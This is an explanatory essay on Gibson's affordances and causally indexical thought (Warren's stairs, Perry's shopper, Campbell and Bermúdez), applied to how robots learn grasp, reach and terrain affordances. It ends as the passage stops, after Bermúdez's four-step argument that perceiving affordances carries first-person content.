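# Affordances and causally indexical content in robot learning

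## What affordances and causally indexical thoughts are

An affordance is a possibility for action that an environment offers to an agent with a given body and abilities. A gap under a fence affords passage to a cat but not to a horse. The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word for a theory of vision, and designers, philosophers and roboticists have since adopted it. Engineers now build affordance models for robots. These models are trained to predict which actions would succeed in a scene, for example where a gripper could hold a mug or whether a doorway is wide enough to drive through.

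Philosophers studying language and thought arrived at a similar idea. Some thoughts, such as "that is too heavy" or "that is within reach", are right or wrong depending on the thinker's strength or arm length. John Campbell called such thoughts causally indexical. A robot that predicts which objects it can lift seems to have similar states. Their correctness depends on the robot's own body, which may suggest that they are already, in some minimal way, about the robot. Whether they are depends largely on what exactly an affordance is and what makes a thought causally indexical.

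### Gibson's affordances

Gibson (1979), in *The Theory of Affordances*, defined an environment's affordances as what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". Gibson's first example is the ground, which supports an animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal and rigid enough for its weight. A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units, but measuring the surface alone isn't enough to determine whether it gives support, because that also depends on the animal's size and weight. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a dog. A seat has to be about knee-high, so a child needs a lower seat than an adult. An object is graspable if it has opposite surfaces closer together than the span of the hand, so a person can grasp a five-inch cube with one hand but not a ten-inch cube.

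Affordances are objective even though they depend on the organism, just as whether a key fits a lock is a fact that depends on both the key and the lock. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez stresses in *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness* (1998) that affordances are properties that objects and surfaces have relative to organisms, not properties of the organisms. They also stay the same when the organism's wants change. For Gibson, a postbox affords posting even when one has no letter to post, and having a letter changes only the attention one pays to the postbox. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had held instead that a postbox invites posting only when one has a letter to post.

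An affordance exists whether or not anyone notices it, so a perceiver can get it wrong. Gibson gives two examples involving glass. In the "visual cliff" experiments of Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk, a sheet of plate glass extended over a drop. The glass was strong enough to support crawling infants, but many would not venture onto it even after patting it with their hands. An adult who walks into a closed glass door makes the opposite mistake, taking a barrier for an opening.

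Affordances depend on an animal's abilities as well as its size. A caged chimpanzee with a stick can reach a banana that was out of reach before, and Gibson counts the stick as an extension of the arm. So what a scene affords can change even if the scene stays the same.

In design, the word "affordance" has a different sense. Donald Norman, whose work brought it into that field, used it for a kind of mental representation, according to the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*. Gibson's affordances are in the world, which leaves open what a creature or a machine must have inside it to respond to them. If affordances were already in the head, there would be no point in asking whether a perceiver represents them. Psychologists who follow Gibson still argue about what affordances are. *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a commentary on the original chapter, attributes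 this dispute partly to how odd affordances look from the traditional point of view.

### Warren's stairs

Gibson gave many examples of affordances but almost no measurements. William Warren supplied some for stair climbing in *Perceiving affordances* (1984). He recruited a group of short men and a group of tall men and varied the riser height, the vertical distance from one step to the next. In the first of three experiments, the men looked at each stairway and judged whether they could climb it on two feet, without using their hands or knees.

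The tall men judged some riser heights, measured in centimetres, to be climbable that the short men judged unclimbable. When Warren divided riser height by leg length, this disagreement almost disappeared. Both groups put the boundary between "climbable" and "unclimbable" at about 0.88 times their own leg length. This number is a body-scaled ratio, which is a measure of the environment divided by a measure of the agent's body. The University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center's *Climbability* gives the same figure but wrongly describes the task as sitting.

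The arithmetic is simple. Warren took leg length to be a person's standing height minus their sitting height. Suppose that one person stands 160 cm tall and measures 85 cm sitting, and that another stands 190 cm and measures 95 cm sitting. Their leg lengths, *L*, are 75 cm and 95 cm. The highest riser that each can climb, *R*, is then

*R* = 0.88 × *L*

which gives 66 cm for the shorter person and about 84 cm for the taller. Now put both in front of a ledge 75 cm high. For the shorter person the ratio of ledge to leg is 75/75 = 1.00, well over the limit. For the taller it is 75/95 = 0.79, comfortably under. The ledge has one height and two answers to the question whether it is climbable, and both answers are facts about the ledge.

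Warren also found that a biomechanical model of climbing predicted where the boundary would fall, so the judgments followed what legs can do. Warren then measured how much energy climbing takes at different riser heights, and the heights that took the least energy predicted the ones that people preferred by eye. Both results are evidence that the men were not only reporting habits or what stairs usually look like. Warren proposed that two kinds of point stand out as the fit between animal and environment varies: critical points, where one way of acting stops working and another has to replace it, and optimal points, where acting takes the least energy. Bodies that differ only in scale should share both.

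The figure of 0.88 is not a universal constant. Leg length doesn't account for strength or flexibility, so an older person with long, stiff legs may be unable to climb a step that the formula counts as climbable. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a critical point, and Franchak and Adolph (2014) complain that formal definitions vary so much that they confuse comparisons across studies. A more durable finding is that people's judgments scale with their own bodies. These judgments also adjust as abilities change. In a 1987 study by Leonard Mark, one of those that the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* singles out, participants quickly revised what they thought they could do after their abilities changed.

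Warren's experiment doesn't show how the men got the right answer. That answer depends on the length of their legs, but it doesn't follow that they had any estimate of that length, or that anything in their heads represented their legs at all.

### "I", "here" and the man in the mirror

An indexical is a word whose reference depends on the context in which it is used. "I" refers to whoever is speaking, "here" to the place where they are speaking and "now" to the time. The philosopher David Kaplan treated the meaning of such a word as a rule that determines what it refers to in each context. Everyone who says "I" follows the same rule, but each speaker refers to themselves.

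John Perry argued in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) that replacing an indexical such as "I" with a name loses something. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, before realising that the sack was in his own cart. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe what he would have put as "I am making a mess".

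Perry then imagines catching sight of himself in a mirror, failing to recognise himself, and thinking "he is making a mess". This belief is true and is about Perry himself, yet it would have made him push his cart faster to catch the man. Replacing "he" with his name does not help, because "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stops only if he also believes "I am John Perry", which contains another indexical. The same problem arises with time. A professor who has known all morning that the department meeting starts at noon sits still in his office at noon, and gets up when he realises that it starts now.

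So I can know a fact about a person who happens to be me without being moved to act. Perry explains this by separating what someone believes from the state they are in when they believe it. Every shopper who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state, and being in that state leads each of them to check their own cart, though each has a belief about a different person. Other people can also believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but only he can believe it by being in that state.

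Philosophers have also drawn a much stronger conclusion from these stories, that no one can act without an indexical thought. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever attacked this conclusion in 2013. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency*, they grant that an "I"-thought gets the shopper to stop but deny that one such case shows what all action requires. They seem right that the examples do not support the stronger conclusion. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, disowns the idea that action needs an inner word for "I" or "now". A drinker who sees a full mug arrive learns something about himself, that there is a beer in front of him, and reaches for it without any such word. The dispute leaves intact the narrower lesson that having information that is in fact about oneself is different from having it in a form that guides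 what one does.

### Causal indexicals

In *Past, Space, and Self* (1994), Campbell extended the notion of an indexical from who, where and when to what one can do. The stock example is "heavy", which can report a weight that a scale can check but can also mean something like "too much for me". Prosser (2015), in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, explains this second use by noting that if you are stronger than I am, some things that are heavy for me are not heavy for you. "Within reach" works the same way, since people's arms differ in length. So does "too wide to get through", said of a box and a doorway, because a strong and agile person can tip the box on its side and a frail one cannot.

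These thoughts are causally indexical, meaning that whether they are correct depends on the thinker's own causal powers, and that they bear directly on what the thinker can do. On Bermúdez's reading of Campbell, grasping such a notion is the same as grasping what it implies for one's own actions. A person may also reflect on how strong they are and how much the box weighs, but according to Campbell, a creature can treat a thing as too heavy without being able to reflect in this way.

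The word "indexical" is used a little loosely here. As Prosser observes of "near" and "left", words like "too heavy" capture a relation between a person and their surroundings, but no rule makes them refer to the speaker or the place of speaking, as one does for "I" and "here". They resemble indexicals because whether the thought is true depends on who is thinking it. If two people look at the same suitcase and both think "too heavy", the thought can be true for one and false for the other.

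The thought "too heavy for her" also concerns somebody's strength, but it specifies whose, and its truth doesn't depend on who thinks it. It is an ordinary judgment about another person, and it takes some learning. Gibson supposed that a child first sees what things afford to her and only later comes to see what they afford to others.

An affordance is therefore different from a causally indexical thought. The suitcase has the affordance of being liftable for a particular person, and that person has the thought. When she thinks "I could manage that", or just sees the suitcase as manageable, she is right because the suitcase is liftable for her.

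### Content, with and without concepts

A state can be correct or incorrect only if it has content, which is how the state represents things as being. Many things carry information without having content in this sense. A bruise, for example, is evidence of a fall but cannot be mistaken. The infant who balks at the glass, however, seems to mistake a surface it could safely crawl across for a drop.

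Without an argument, one should say only that behaviour looks like it involves content. Bermúdez offers a test for when explaining it requires content. If a fixed law connects the stimulus to the response, one can and should explain the behaviour without mentioning content. He thinks that much insect behaviour is like this. A digger wasp's movements may draw on information about the wasp itself, but one still need not explain them by what the wasp takes to be true. One needs content when the law breaks down. Misperception is a main reason it does, because an animal that misperceives acts in ways one could not have predicted from the layout of its surroundings. This test will matter for robots, whose errors are easy to produce and count.

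Nonconceptual content is content that a creature or system can have without possessing the concepts needed to state it. We need words like "surface" and "support" to describe what the infant gets wrong, but the infant has none of them. Adults are often in the same position, since few of Warren's climbers could have stated the ratio their judgments followed. Philosophers turned to the idea as part of a wider effort to explain features of experience by its content. Bermúdez and Macpherson trace this effort in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience* (1998). Causally indexical states are natural candidates for nonconceptual content. If the whole significance of "too heavy" lies in its implications for perception and action, a creature can grasp it without a concept of weight or of itself.

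Gibson would have resisted putting things this way, because on his theory animals pick up information that is already in the light and don't need inner representations. Those who want both affordances and content have to add the content. Prosser does so in *Affordances and Phenomenal Character in Spatial Perception* (2011) by treating the relations Gibson described as what experience represents. This addition is reasonable, but anyone who rejects it will think that several of the later disputes don't arise.

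### Two features that come apart

The definition of causally indexical content has two parts that are easy to confuse. First, whether the content is correct depends on the thinker's powers. Second, the content bears directly on what the thinker does, without requiring a further belief about who the thinker is. "Too heavy" meets both conditions, but some other states meet only one.

The professor's thought that the meeting starts now leads him to get up without any further premise about who he is or what time it is. But the thought's correctness doesn't depend on his powers, since it would be just as true if he had broken both legs.

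For the reverse case, imagine a warehouse robot whose software sorts every parcel into "liftable" and "not liftable", writes the verdict to a maintenance log and never consults the log again. The verdicts are about what this arm can lift. Fit a weaker motor, and yesterday's correct entry becomes an error today. Here correctness varies with the robot's powers and the verdict has no bearing on anything that the robot does. (Someone who follows Bermúdez's test strictly may refuse to call the entry content at all, since it explains none of the robot's behaviour. The dependence on the motor is there either way.)

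Treating affordances and causally indexical thoughts as the same thing makes the step from affordances to the self look too easy. Whether a state is correct can depend on something the state doesn't represent. A bathroom scale gives the right number of kilograms only where gravity has its usual strength, but we wouldn't say that it represents gravity. Similarly, the fact that whether something is liftable depends on me doesn't by itself show that I represent myself when I judge it liftable. A better argument would start from how the judgment is used, because in Perry's supermarket example the shopper needs an "I" thought in order to act. In an example from Prosser, Smith and Jones both want Smith's arm to go up. Smith can just raise it, whereas Jones has to reach over and lift it, even if they agree on every fact about Smith that can be stated using his name. Whatever Smith has and Jones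 lacks is closely tied to being Smith, but it is less clear that it includes a representation of Smith.

Self-concerning information is information about the system that has it, whether or not the system represents itself. Self-representation also requires an element in the system's state that stands for the system. Gibson held that to perceive the world is to perceive oneself along with it, while Campbell, in *Objects and Objectivity* (1994), allows that an animal may exploit its relations to things without thinking about itself. The disagreement also applies to robots, whose internal states researchers can inspect. When an affordance model marks a mug as graspable, that state may refer to the robot whose gripper would do the grasping, or it may only depend on that robot for its correctness. If it does refer to the robot, it remains to be settled whether the robot is thereby aware of itself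 or only has something that self-awareness requires.

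## How robots learn what they can grasp, reach and cross

We need to know how a robot comes to classify an object as graspable before we can judge whether that classification refers to the robot or only depends on it. Usually the robot learns by trial and error. A robot, or a simulation of one, attempts an action thousands or millions of times, and a sensor or simulator records which attempts worked. A neural network then learns to predict the outcome from what the robot's sensors registered before the attempt. Models of grasping and of crossing terrain are trained in much this way, while models of reaching often replace the attempts with geometric calculations.

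### Grasping

In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) let a two-armed Baxter robot grab at objects on a table for 700 hours. A camera on the robot's head photographed the table, software picked out a region that seemed to contain an object, and an arm moved to 25 cm above it. The software then chose a point and a gripper angle at random. The gripper went down, closed and rose 20 cm, and its force sensor determined whether the attempt counted as a success. People only switched the robot on and put objects on the table. Of the 40,287 random attempts, 8% succeeded.

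From these records, Pinto and Gupta trained a network to estimate

*p* = P(success | image patch, gripper angle)

The patch is a square cut from the photograph around the point where the gripper would close. The network gives a separate probability for each of 18 angles, from 0° to 170°, because a gripper may close easily across a hairbrush handle but not along it.

Training adjusts the network so as to shrink a penalty, called the loss. For an attempt with outcome *y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the loss is

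loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

If the network gives a grasp a 90% chance of success, the loss is about 2.3 (−log 0.1) when the grasp fails and about 0.1 when it succeeds. Each attempt tests a single angle, so the loss applies only to the output for that angle and not to the other 17.

Next, the partly trained network scored 800 patches at all 18 angles, and the robot was more likely to try grasps with high scores. The success rate rose to 38%. The failures also became more useful for training, because many were grasps that the network had wrongly scored highly. On 15 objects absent from the training data, the final network predicted 79.5% of outcomes correctly. Guessing would get half right, and hand-written rules about an object's width got about 60%.

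Baxter's gripper opens to 75 mm and closes only to 37 mm, so a pencil slips through it at any angle. The network isn't given these measurements, but every attempt to grasp an object that is too thin fails, and from these failures the network learns to give low scores to similar-looking objects.

Researchers have since moved much of this work into simulation. *GraspGen* (Murali, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2025) splits the task between two networks. The first takes the object's shape as a cloud of points in space and proposes grasps by refining random gripper poses in ten steps. The second, the discriminator, takes the shape and one proposed pose and outputs a probability of success. It trains on the same kind of loss as Baxter's network, but its labels come from a simulator in which a gripper closes on the object and shakes it. The grasp counts as a success if the gripper still holds the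 object stably afterwards. The discriminator also trains on the first network's mistakes, such as poses in which a finger slightly overlaps the object, because standard collections of failed grasps may not include them.

Murali and colleagues produced about 17 million labelled grasps for each of three grippers, two with fingers and one with a suction cup. They needed separate labels because a grasp that works for one gripper may be useless for another. *Consensus-Driven Uncertainty for Robotic Grasping based on RGB Perception* (2025) used two kinds of robot hand, one of which, a parallel gripper, could not grasp an egg carton in any configuration.

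The GraspGen simulations use a free-floating gripper with no arm. A high score therefore means that this gripper would hold the object if it reached the grasp position. A motion planner must then check whether the arm can move the gripper there.

### Reaching

Whether an arm can bring its hand to a place depends on the lengths of its links and the range of its joints. Engineers usually know these exactly, so they can compute what the arm can reach. Forward kinematics goes from a set of joint angles to the position and orientation of the hand. Inverse kinematics goes the other way, looking for joint angles that would put the hand in a given pose. A pose is reachable if at least one solution exists in which the arm doesn't run into itself. Walter, Külz and colleagues (2026), in *RAM*, write this as a function of the arm's build *M* and the pose *P*:

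Ψ(*M*, *P*) = 1 if some joint angles θ give *f*(*M*, θ) = *P* without self-collision, and 0 otherwise

where *f* is the forward kinematics. The arm's build appears in the definition, as it must, since the same pose can be reachable for one arm and not for another. It need not appear among the inputs of a network that learns the function for a single arm.

Zacharias, Borst and Hirzinger, in *The Capability Map*, found that an arm can reach some regions only from certain directions, much as a person can get a hand to the back of a deep shelf only with the fingers pointing forwards. Simple distance is therefore a poor guide. Dupoiron, Michaud and Roberge (2026), in *HERON*, recount how Zacharias's group made its early maps. The group first sampled joint angles evenly and recorded where the hand ended up. This skewed the map, because in some postures a large turn of a joint barely moves the hand,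 and the samples pile up there. The alternative is to divide the space around the arm into small cubes and try *N* hand orientations in each one with inverse kinematics. If *r* of them have a solution, then

reachability score = *r* / *N*

so a cube that the hand can enter in 10 out of 50 orientations scores 0.2.

A robot can also learn such a map from its own movements. *Reaching for the unreachable* describes a humanoid robot that learned to estimate how well it could reach an object it was looking at, using the motor signals that controlled its gaze. It then walked toward the object, guided by this estimate, until the object was within good reach.

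Current systems combine computation with learning, mainly for speed. Dupoiron and colleagues use an arm that reaches 1.3 m, mounted on a wheeled base. To map where the arm can reach, they divide a cube of space 2.56 m wide into about two million 2 cm cubes and test 50 orientations in each, taking obstacles into account. Computing one map takes about 90 minutes. They made roughly 1,000 maps and trained a network to predict the map from the obstacles alone, which takes 115 milliseconds. To run that fast on the robot's own computer, the network does its arithmetic at reduced precision, which makes it less accurate. On a 51-step scale, 95% of its scores are within three steps of the computed ones, compared with within one step at full precision. The errors are largest at the edges of the arm's range.

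Two details of this system matter for the question of the self. First, the depth camera sees the arm as well as the obstacles, so the software erases the arm from the scene before computing the training maps. The network's input is therefore a map of everything except the robot, although all of its output depends on the robot. Second, the output map does not yet steer the base, though Dupoiron and colleagues intend it to. For now, like the warehouse robot's maintenance log, its correctness depends on the arm, but it doesn't affect the arm's behaviour. By contrast, *Learning Differentiable Reachability Maps for Optimization-based Humanoid Motion Generation* (2025) builds a learned map into the calculation that plans a humanoid's movements.

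### Crossing terrain

*To afford or not to afford* (Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues, 2007) describes an early robot that learned what it could drive through. The robot had a 3D range scanner and seven ready-made movements, from a sharp right turn to a sharp left turn. The researchers scattered boxes, cylinders and spheres in front of it, had it make one of the movements, and used its odometry, the record of how far it had travelled, to label the attempt a success or a failure. They did this first in a simulator and then checked the results on the real robot.

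The task differs from avoiding obstacles, because bumping into something doesn't count as failure if the thing gives way. A sphere rolls aside and a box does not. For each movement *b*, the robot learned a function

*c*(scan, *b*) = 1 if the movement would succeed, and 0 if something would stop it

from 2,000 random scenes, and then predicted about 95% of outcomes correctly in 1,000 new ones. Each scan yielded 35,100 numbers, of which only about 1% turned out to matter, and these came from the part of the scene that lay in the direction of the movement. In a separate experiment the robot trained only on cylinders lying on their sides, which roll or don't roll depending on how they are turned. It then classed all the boxes and upright cylinders as impassable and 83% of the spheres as passable, though it had never met any of them.

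Guaman Castro, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), in *VAMOS*, divide the work in a way that makes the robot's contribution easy to isolate. A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, looks at the camera picture and a goal and proposes several paths. It trained on recordings from different robots, and its proposals don't take account of what the present one can do. A second, much smaller network then scores the paths for a particular robot. It computes

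*F*(*M*, *x*, *y*, *a*) = P(this robot's controller gets across point (*x*, *y*) when heading in direction *a*)

where *M* is a map of ground heights around the robot. To train it, the researchers generated random terrain in a simulator, put the robot at a point, ran its controller for a moment in one of eight directions and noted success or failure. A path is only as good as its worst point, so its score is the minimum along the way. A path with scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10 gets 0.10.

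The researchers tested this by having a four-legged robot (Spot) and a wheeled one (Hound) try to get onto a raised floor that had a staircase and a ramp side by side. Without the scoring network, Hound tried the stairs in four runs out of ten and failed each time. With it, Hound took the ramp in nine runs and succeeded each time. Spot reached the raised floor in every run with or without the network, but chose the stairs in eight runs with it and four without. The vision-language model was the same in all cases, so Hound's improvement came from the scoring network, which was trained for Hound.

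The test was small, with ten runs per condition, and the researchers had already tuned the vision-language model on hand-drawn paths up the same stairs and ramp. Spot walks with its manufacturer's controller, but the researchers trained the scoring network in simulation with a stand-in controller. The scores therefore describe what Spot's body could do under the stand-in, and they help the real Spot to the extent that the two controllers have similar abilities.

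### Regions that people marked

Computer vision researchers also use "affordance" in another sense, for the part of an object that serves some action, such as the handle of a mug for grasping or the blade of a knife for cutting. They train networks on pictures in which people have outlined these parts. Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models*, use one standard collection, the UMD dataset, which covers seven kinds of affordance in about 26,000 images. They distinguish training on such outlines from two looser forms of training. One uses pictures of people handling things, labelled only with the action. The other relies on general links between words and images, so that a user can ask about any verb.

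The loss can be the same as for a robot's grasps, with one prediction per pixel instead of one per attempt, but *y* comes from a different source. For Baxter, *y* = 1 meant that its gripper had lifted something, whereas in the UMD images it means that a person considered that part of the object suitable. Pinto and Gupta avoided such labels partly because people tend to mark the handle of a cup even when a gripper could hold the cup in several other places. People also can't mark every workable grasp, so an unmarked region isn't evidence that a grasp there would fail. And a person would mark a pencil as graspable, although Baxter can't pick it up.

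Some researchers treat independence from any particular body as an advantage. Oh, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026), in *VLAff*, extract affordances from about 204,000 episodes of first-person video of people using their hands. Software finds where the fingertips meet the object, reconstructs the pose of the hand and paints the hand out of the picture. Oh and colleagues call the resulting affordances "embodiment-agnostic", because a robot can use the point of contact and the direction of movement whatever its own hand looks like. This is convincing for the point of contact but less so for the grasp, which is still specified in terms of a human body, as 96 numbers that give the rotation of the wrist and of 15 joints in the hand.

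Vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a spoken or written instruction into movements, now use affordances of this second kind as an intermediate step. In *AffordanceVLA* (Yu, You and colleagues, 2026), the model predicts which object to handle, where to touch it, and its shape and position in space before it predicts any movement. Training for this step used 8.8 million examples of people's annotations. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test of how well robots cope with changed conditions, the added step improved performance by 38.2% over the original model.

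Information flows in one direction through the system's three stages. The first combines the image and the instruction, the second predicts affordances from that combination, and the third produces movements from the combination and the affordances. The robot's own state, such as its joint positions, enters only at the third stage. So if two robots receive the same image and instruction, but one has its arm folded and the other has it stretched out, the model predicts the same affordances for both, and only the movements can differ.

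*Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2025) warns that affordances predicted in this way don't guarantee that an action is feasible, and that planning and control usually have to follow. By Gibson's definition, a heatmap on a mug handle shows at most what the mug affords to someone with a hand like the annotator's. Calling it an affordance for the robot assumes that the robot's hand is similar enough. Models that learn from a robot's own successes and failures are better test cases for the philosophical question, because the correctness of their predictions depends on that robot from the start.

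### Effect, entity and behaviour

Şahin and colleagues wanted a definition of affordance that a robot could use, but found that existing definitions differed on where affordances are located. The psychologist Michael Turvey had located them in the environment. Thomas Stoffregen objected that an animal that perceived only facts about its environment would still have to work out what was available to it, and he located affordances in the animal and environment together. Anthony Chemero defined them as relations between an animal's abilities and features of its surroundings.

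Şahin and colleagues also began with a relation, between environment and agent, and then asked which part of each was involved. For the environment they put an "entity", meaning whatever the robot's sensors register before it acts. For the agent they put a "behaviour", a routine such as lifting with the right hand. They added the effect that the behaviour produces, which gives

(effect, (entity, behaviour))

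After lifting a black can with its right hand, a robot can store the record (lifted, (black can, lift with right hand)), where "black can" stands for a list of sensor values. The robot can't predict anything from this record until it groups it with others, for example by finding that cans of any colour go up when it lifts them, or that either hand works. On this account, an affordance is a relation between such groups. The robot can look up the effect it wants and find the combinations of entity and behaviour that produce it.

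They then argued that much of the dispute over where affordances are located comes from people describing the same situation from different perspectives without saying so. Their example is a robot dog approaching a ball while a person watches.

| Perspective | Formula | Where the agent appears |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (the dog) | (effect, (entity, behaviour)) | Only through its behaviour |
| Observer (the person) | (effect, (agent, (entity, behaviour))) | As a separate term |
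| Environment (the ball) | (effect, (agent, behaviour)) | As a separate term; the entity drops out because there is only one |

The agent is thus an explicit term for an onlooker but not for the dog. Şahin and colleagues justify leaving it out by saying that a behaviour implicitly represents the body that carries it out. The dog also has less to keep track of than an onlooker, who may watch a dog, a mouse and a child and need to record which of them can push the ball. The dog's records all come from the dog, so an "agent" column would have the same entry in every row and would not help the dog predict what it can do.

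Şahin and colleagues mention that one might speculate about linking the missing agent term to a concept of self when the affordances are one's own, but they call the matter controversial and say it is too early to discuss it. They do note that a person would store different things when observing a mouse and when observing himself, because the record of his own behaviour includes motor signals.

The researchers also tested their driving robot on a task modelled on a follow-up to Warren's stair experiment, in which people judged whether they could walk through openings of various widths. They put two boxes in front of the robot and varied the gap between them. The robot correctly classed gaps as passable or not, and the narrowest gap it accepted was closely related to its own width. They write that an onlooker would rightly conclude that the affordance depends on the ratio of the gap's width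 to the robot's. But nothing in the robot's processing corresponds to a gap, a width or even an object. They take the match between gap and body only as a sign that the robot learned from physical contact with its surroundings.

This is a reason not to read too much into body-scaled judgments, in people as well as in robots. The experiment is weaker than Warren's in one respect, because Warren compared short and tall climbers. With a robot of only one width, a fixed limit in centimetres and a fixed ratio to the body make identical predictions.

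### Four routes from the body into the model

If a network's predictions depend on a robot's body, the network must get information about that body. It can do so in four ways, and a single system may use several of them.

Success labels are the most common training signal. The gripper's opening, the arm's length and the strength of the motors help determine which attempts succeed, and the network adjusts to the pattern of successes. Baxter's network learned its 37 mm limit this way, and Dupoiron and colleagues' network learned the 1.3 m reach of its arm. But the body stops shaping the network when training ends. If someone fits a different gripper, the network's outputs don't adjust to it until the network trains on new attempts.

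The body also affects the form of the inputs and outputs, through the camera frame and the action space (the set of actions that the network can choose among or evaluate). Pinto and Gupta cut their image patches to 1.5 times the size of the gripper's fingertips in the image, so the scale of the network's input depends on the gripper. The terrain map in VAMOS is centred on the robot. The humanoid that measured reachability by its gaze received positions as settings of its own motors. Among outputs, a grasp pose specifies where to put a particular gripper. *Grasp-MPC* (2025) used a grasp model trained on one gripper with a different gripper, and had to add a 10 cm offset to the predicted poses. The network's output meant "put the gripper here" for a gripper of the original shape, so the same numbers would have put the new gripper in the wrong place.

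Engineers can instead give the network a description of the body, called an embodiment descriptor. Walter and colleagues do this for arms, giving their network the link length, sideways offset and twist for each joint. They trained it on 30,000 arm designs. On new designs, it correctly classified 84% of poses as reachable or unreachable, averaged over the two classes. Researchers can test such a network by changing the description while keeping the pose fixed and seeing whether the answer changes. A 2026 study does this for grasping, using models that take a gripper's dimensions as input.

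Walter and colleagues rescale every arm so that its links add up to 1, and measure hand positions on the same scale, so their network never receives a length in metres. For an arm whose links add up to 1.2 m, a point 0.9 m away is at 0.75. This is a body-scaled ratio like Warren's, except that they do the division before the network receives any input.

A person or program has to keep a descriptor accurate. If a link bends in a collision and nobody updates the descriptor, the network goes on making predictions for the straight arm. A network can avoid this problem if it receives a history of recent movement, such as the last second of motor commands and the movements that followed. When the robot picks up a heavy load, the same command turns the joint less than before, and the network can use the difference to lower its estimate of what else the robot can lift, without anyone measuring the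 load or entering it. Guaman Castro and colleagues argue that a navigation model shared among many robots has to infer each robot's capabilities from its observations, and that this causes poor performance on anything but simple, flat ground. This is an argument for their own design rather than a measurement, and some robots do infer the properties of their bodies from movement or learn explicit self-models.

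### An arm with a reach of 0.85 metres

An invented and simplified example shows how much the labels can do by themselves. An arm with a reach of 0.85 m stands on a table. Engineers place a cup at thousands of different distances, let the arm try to touch it, and record the results. Every attempt within 0.85 m succeeds and every attempt beyond it fails. They then train a very small network whose only input is the distance *d* to the cup in metres, as measured by a camera:

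*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *wd*))

Training sets the numbers *b* and *w*. Suppose it sets *b* to 85 and *w* to −100. For a cup at 0.80 m, *b* + *wd* is 5 and *p* is about 0.99. For a cup at 0.90 m, the sum is −5 and *p* is less than 0.01, so the network rejects the cup.

The network's output switches from yes to no where *b* + *wd* = 0, which is at *d* = 85/100 = 0.85, the length of the arm. This length is the ratio of the two learned numbers that the network uses to judge cups, although arm length is not an input and neither number equals it. In a real network with millions of such numbers, the boundary would be spread over many of them and much harder to find.

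The engineers then fit an arm with a reach of 1.10 m. The cup at 0.90 m is now within reach, but the network still classifies it as out of reach because neither *d* nor the two learned numbers have changed. If the input had been distance divided by arm length, the new arm would have lowered it from 0.90/0.85 = 1.06 to 0.90/1.10 = 0.82, and the output of a network with its limit at 1 would have changed at once.

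The attempts would have had the same results, and training would have produced the same *b* and *w*, if the arm had been 1.10 m long but a safety setting in its software had stopped it from extending beyond 0.85 m. So nothing inside the network shows whether the boundary at 0.85 m comes from the arm's length or from a safety setting. If the boundary stands for anything about the robot, it stands for how far the robot could reach during training, whatever the reason for the limit.

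## The view that perceiving an affordance is already being aware of oneself

On one influential view, a creature can be aware of itself without picking itself out as one more object in the scene, because part of what it perceives in its surroundings is what it can do there. The idea comes from Gibson, and Bermúdez turned it into an argument about content in *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness*. If this view is right, the network that learned a reach of 0.85 m may give verdicts on cups that are also about itself, even though it never received the length of its arm.

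### The self in the field of view

Gibson wrote that "information about the self accompanies information about the environment, and the two are inseparable", a thesis that Bermúdez (2024), in *Self-Consciousness*, describes as the co-perception of self and environment. Schopenhauer and Wittgenstein, by contrast, thought that perception leaves the perceiver out. Schopenhauer compared the self to the eye, which sees everything except itself, and Wittgenstein wrote that nothing in the visual field allows you to infer that an eye sees it.

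Gibson's simplest evidence comes from the edges of the visual field. At any moment, a person's own head hides about half of the surrounding scene, and the nose juts into almost every view. Hands also look different from other objects. A ball looks smaller and smaller as it flies away, but a hand never looks smaller than it does at arm's length. The light reaching the eyes therefore carries information about which things are parts of the perceiver.

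Vision also carries information about the perceiver's own movement. As you walk towards a wall, the point you are heading for stays still while everything around it streams outwards, so the still point specifies where you are going. In 1973 Lishman and Lee put people in a room whose walls and ceiling could slide over a fixed floor. When the walls slid, people who couldn't see their feet felt that they were moving. Young children in such a room sway and lose their balance, and in a later study eight-week-old infants, too young to crawl, moved their heads to compensate. None of these people had moved before the walls did, so the impression of movement must have come from vision.

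Affordances are a further source of such information. Someone who sees that a gap is wide enough to get through learns about the gap and herself at the same time. Bermúdez calls all such information "self-specifying", and it is self-concerning in the sense introduced earlier. He concedes that a critic can accept all of Gibson's observations about noses and hands and still deny that anyone sees a self, but his own argument requires only that perception provide this information.

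In *Five Kinds of Self-Knowledge* (1988), the psychologist Ulric Neisser called the self that one perceives in this way the "ecological self". It is the self in relation to its physical surroundings, the one who is here, doing this. Neisser distinguished it from four other selves based on other kinds of information, such as the "extended self", which depends on memory and anticipation. He thought the ecological self is present from the start of life, and that the evidence refutes the old idea that young infants cannot tell themselves from their surroundings.

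Some of that evidence concerns reaching. Jeffrey Field found in 1976 that 15-week-old infants were less likely to reach for an object the further away it was. Infants grow fast and their control of their arms changes quickly, so Bermúdez finds it striking that they judge what is within reach fairly accurately so early. But the result doesn't show that they scale distance to their own arms. As with the robot of only one width, infants of a single age could produce the same pattern by relying on a fixed distance.

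### From action to first-person content

The argument of Bermúdez's fifth chapter has four steps:

1. Anyone who perceives an affordance picks up information about their own possibilities for action.
2. What marks out first-person beliefs is their immediate bearing on what the believer does.
3. Perceiving an affordance bears on what the perceiver does in the same immediate way.
4. Perceptions of affordances therefore have first-person content. Since animals and infants can have them without the concept "I", this content is nonconceptual.

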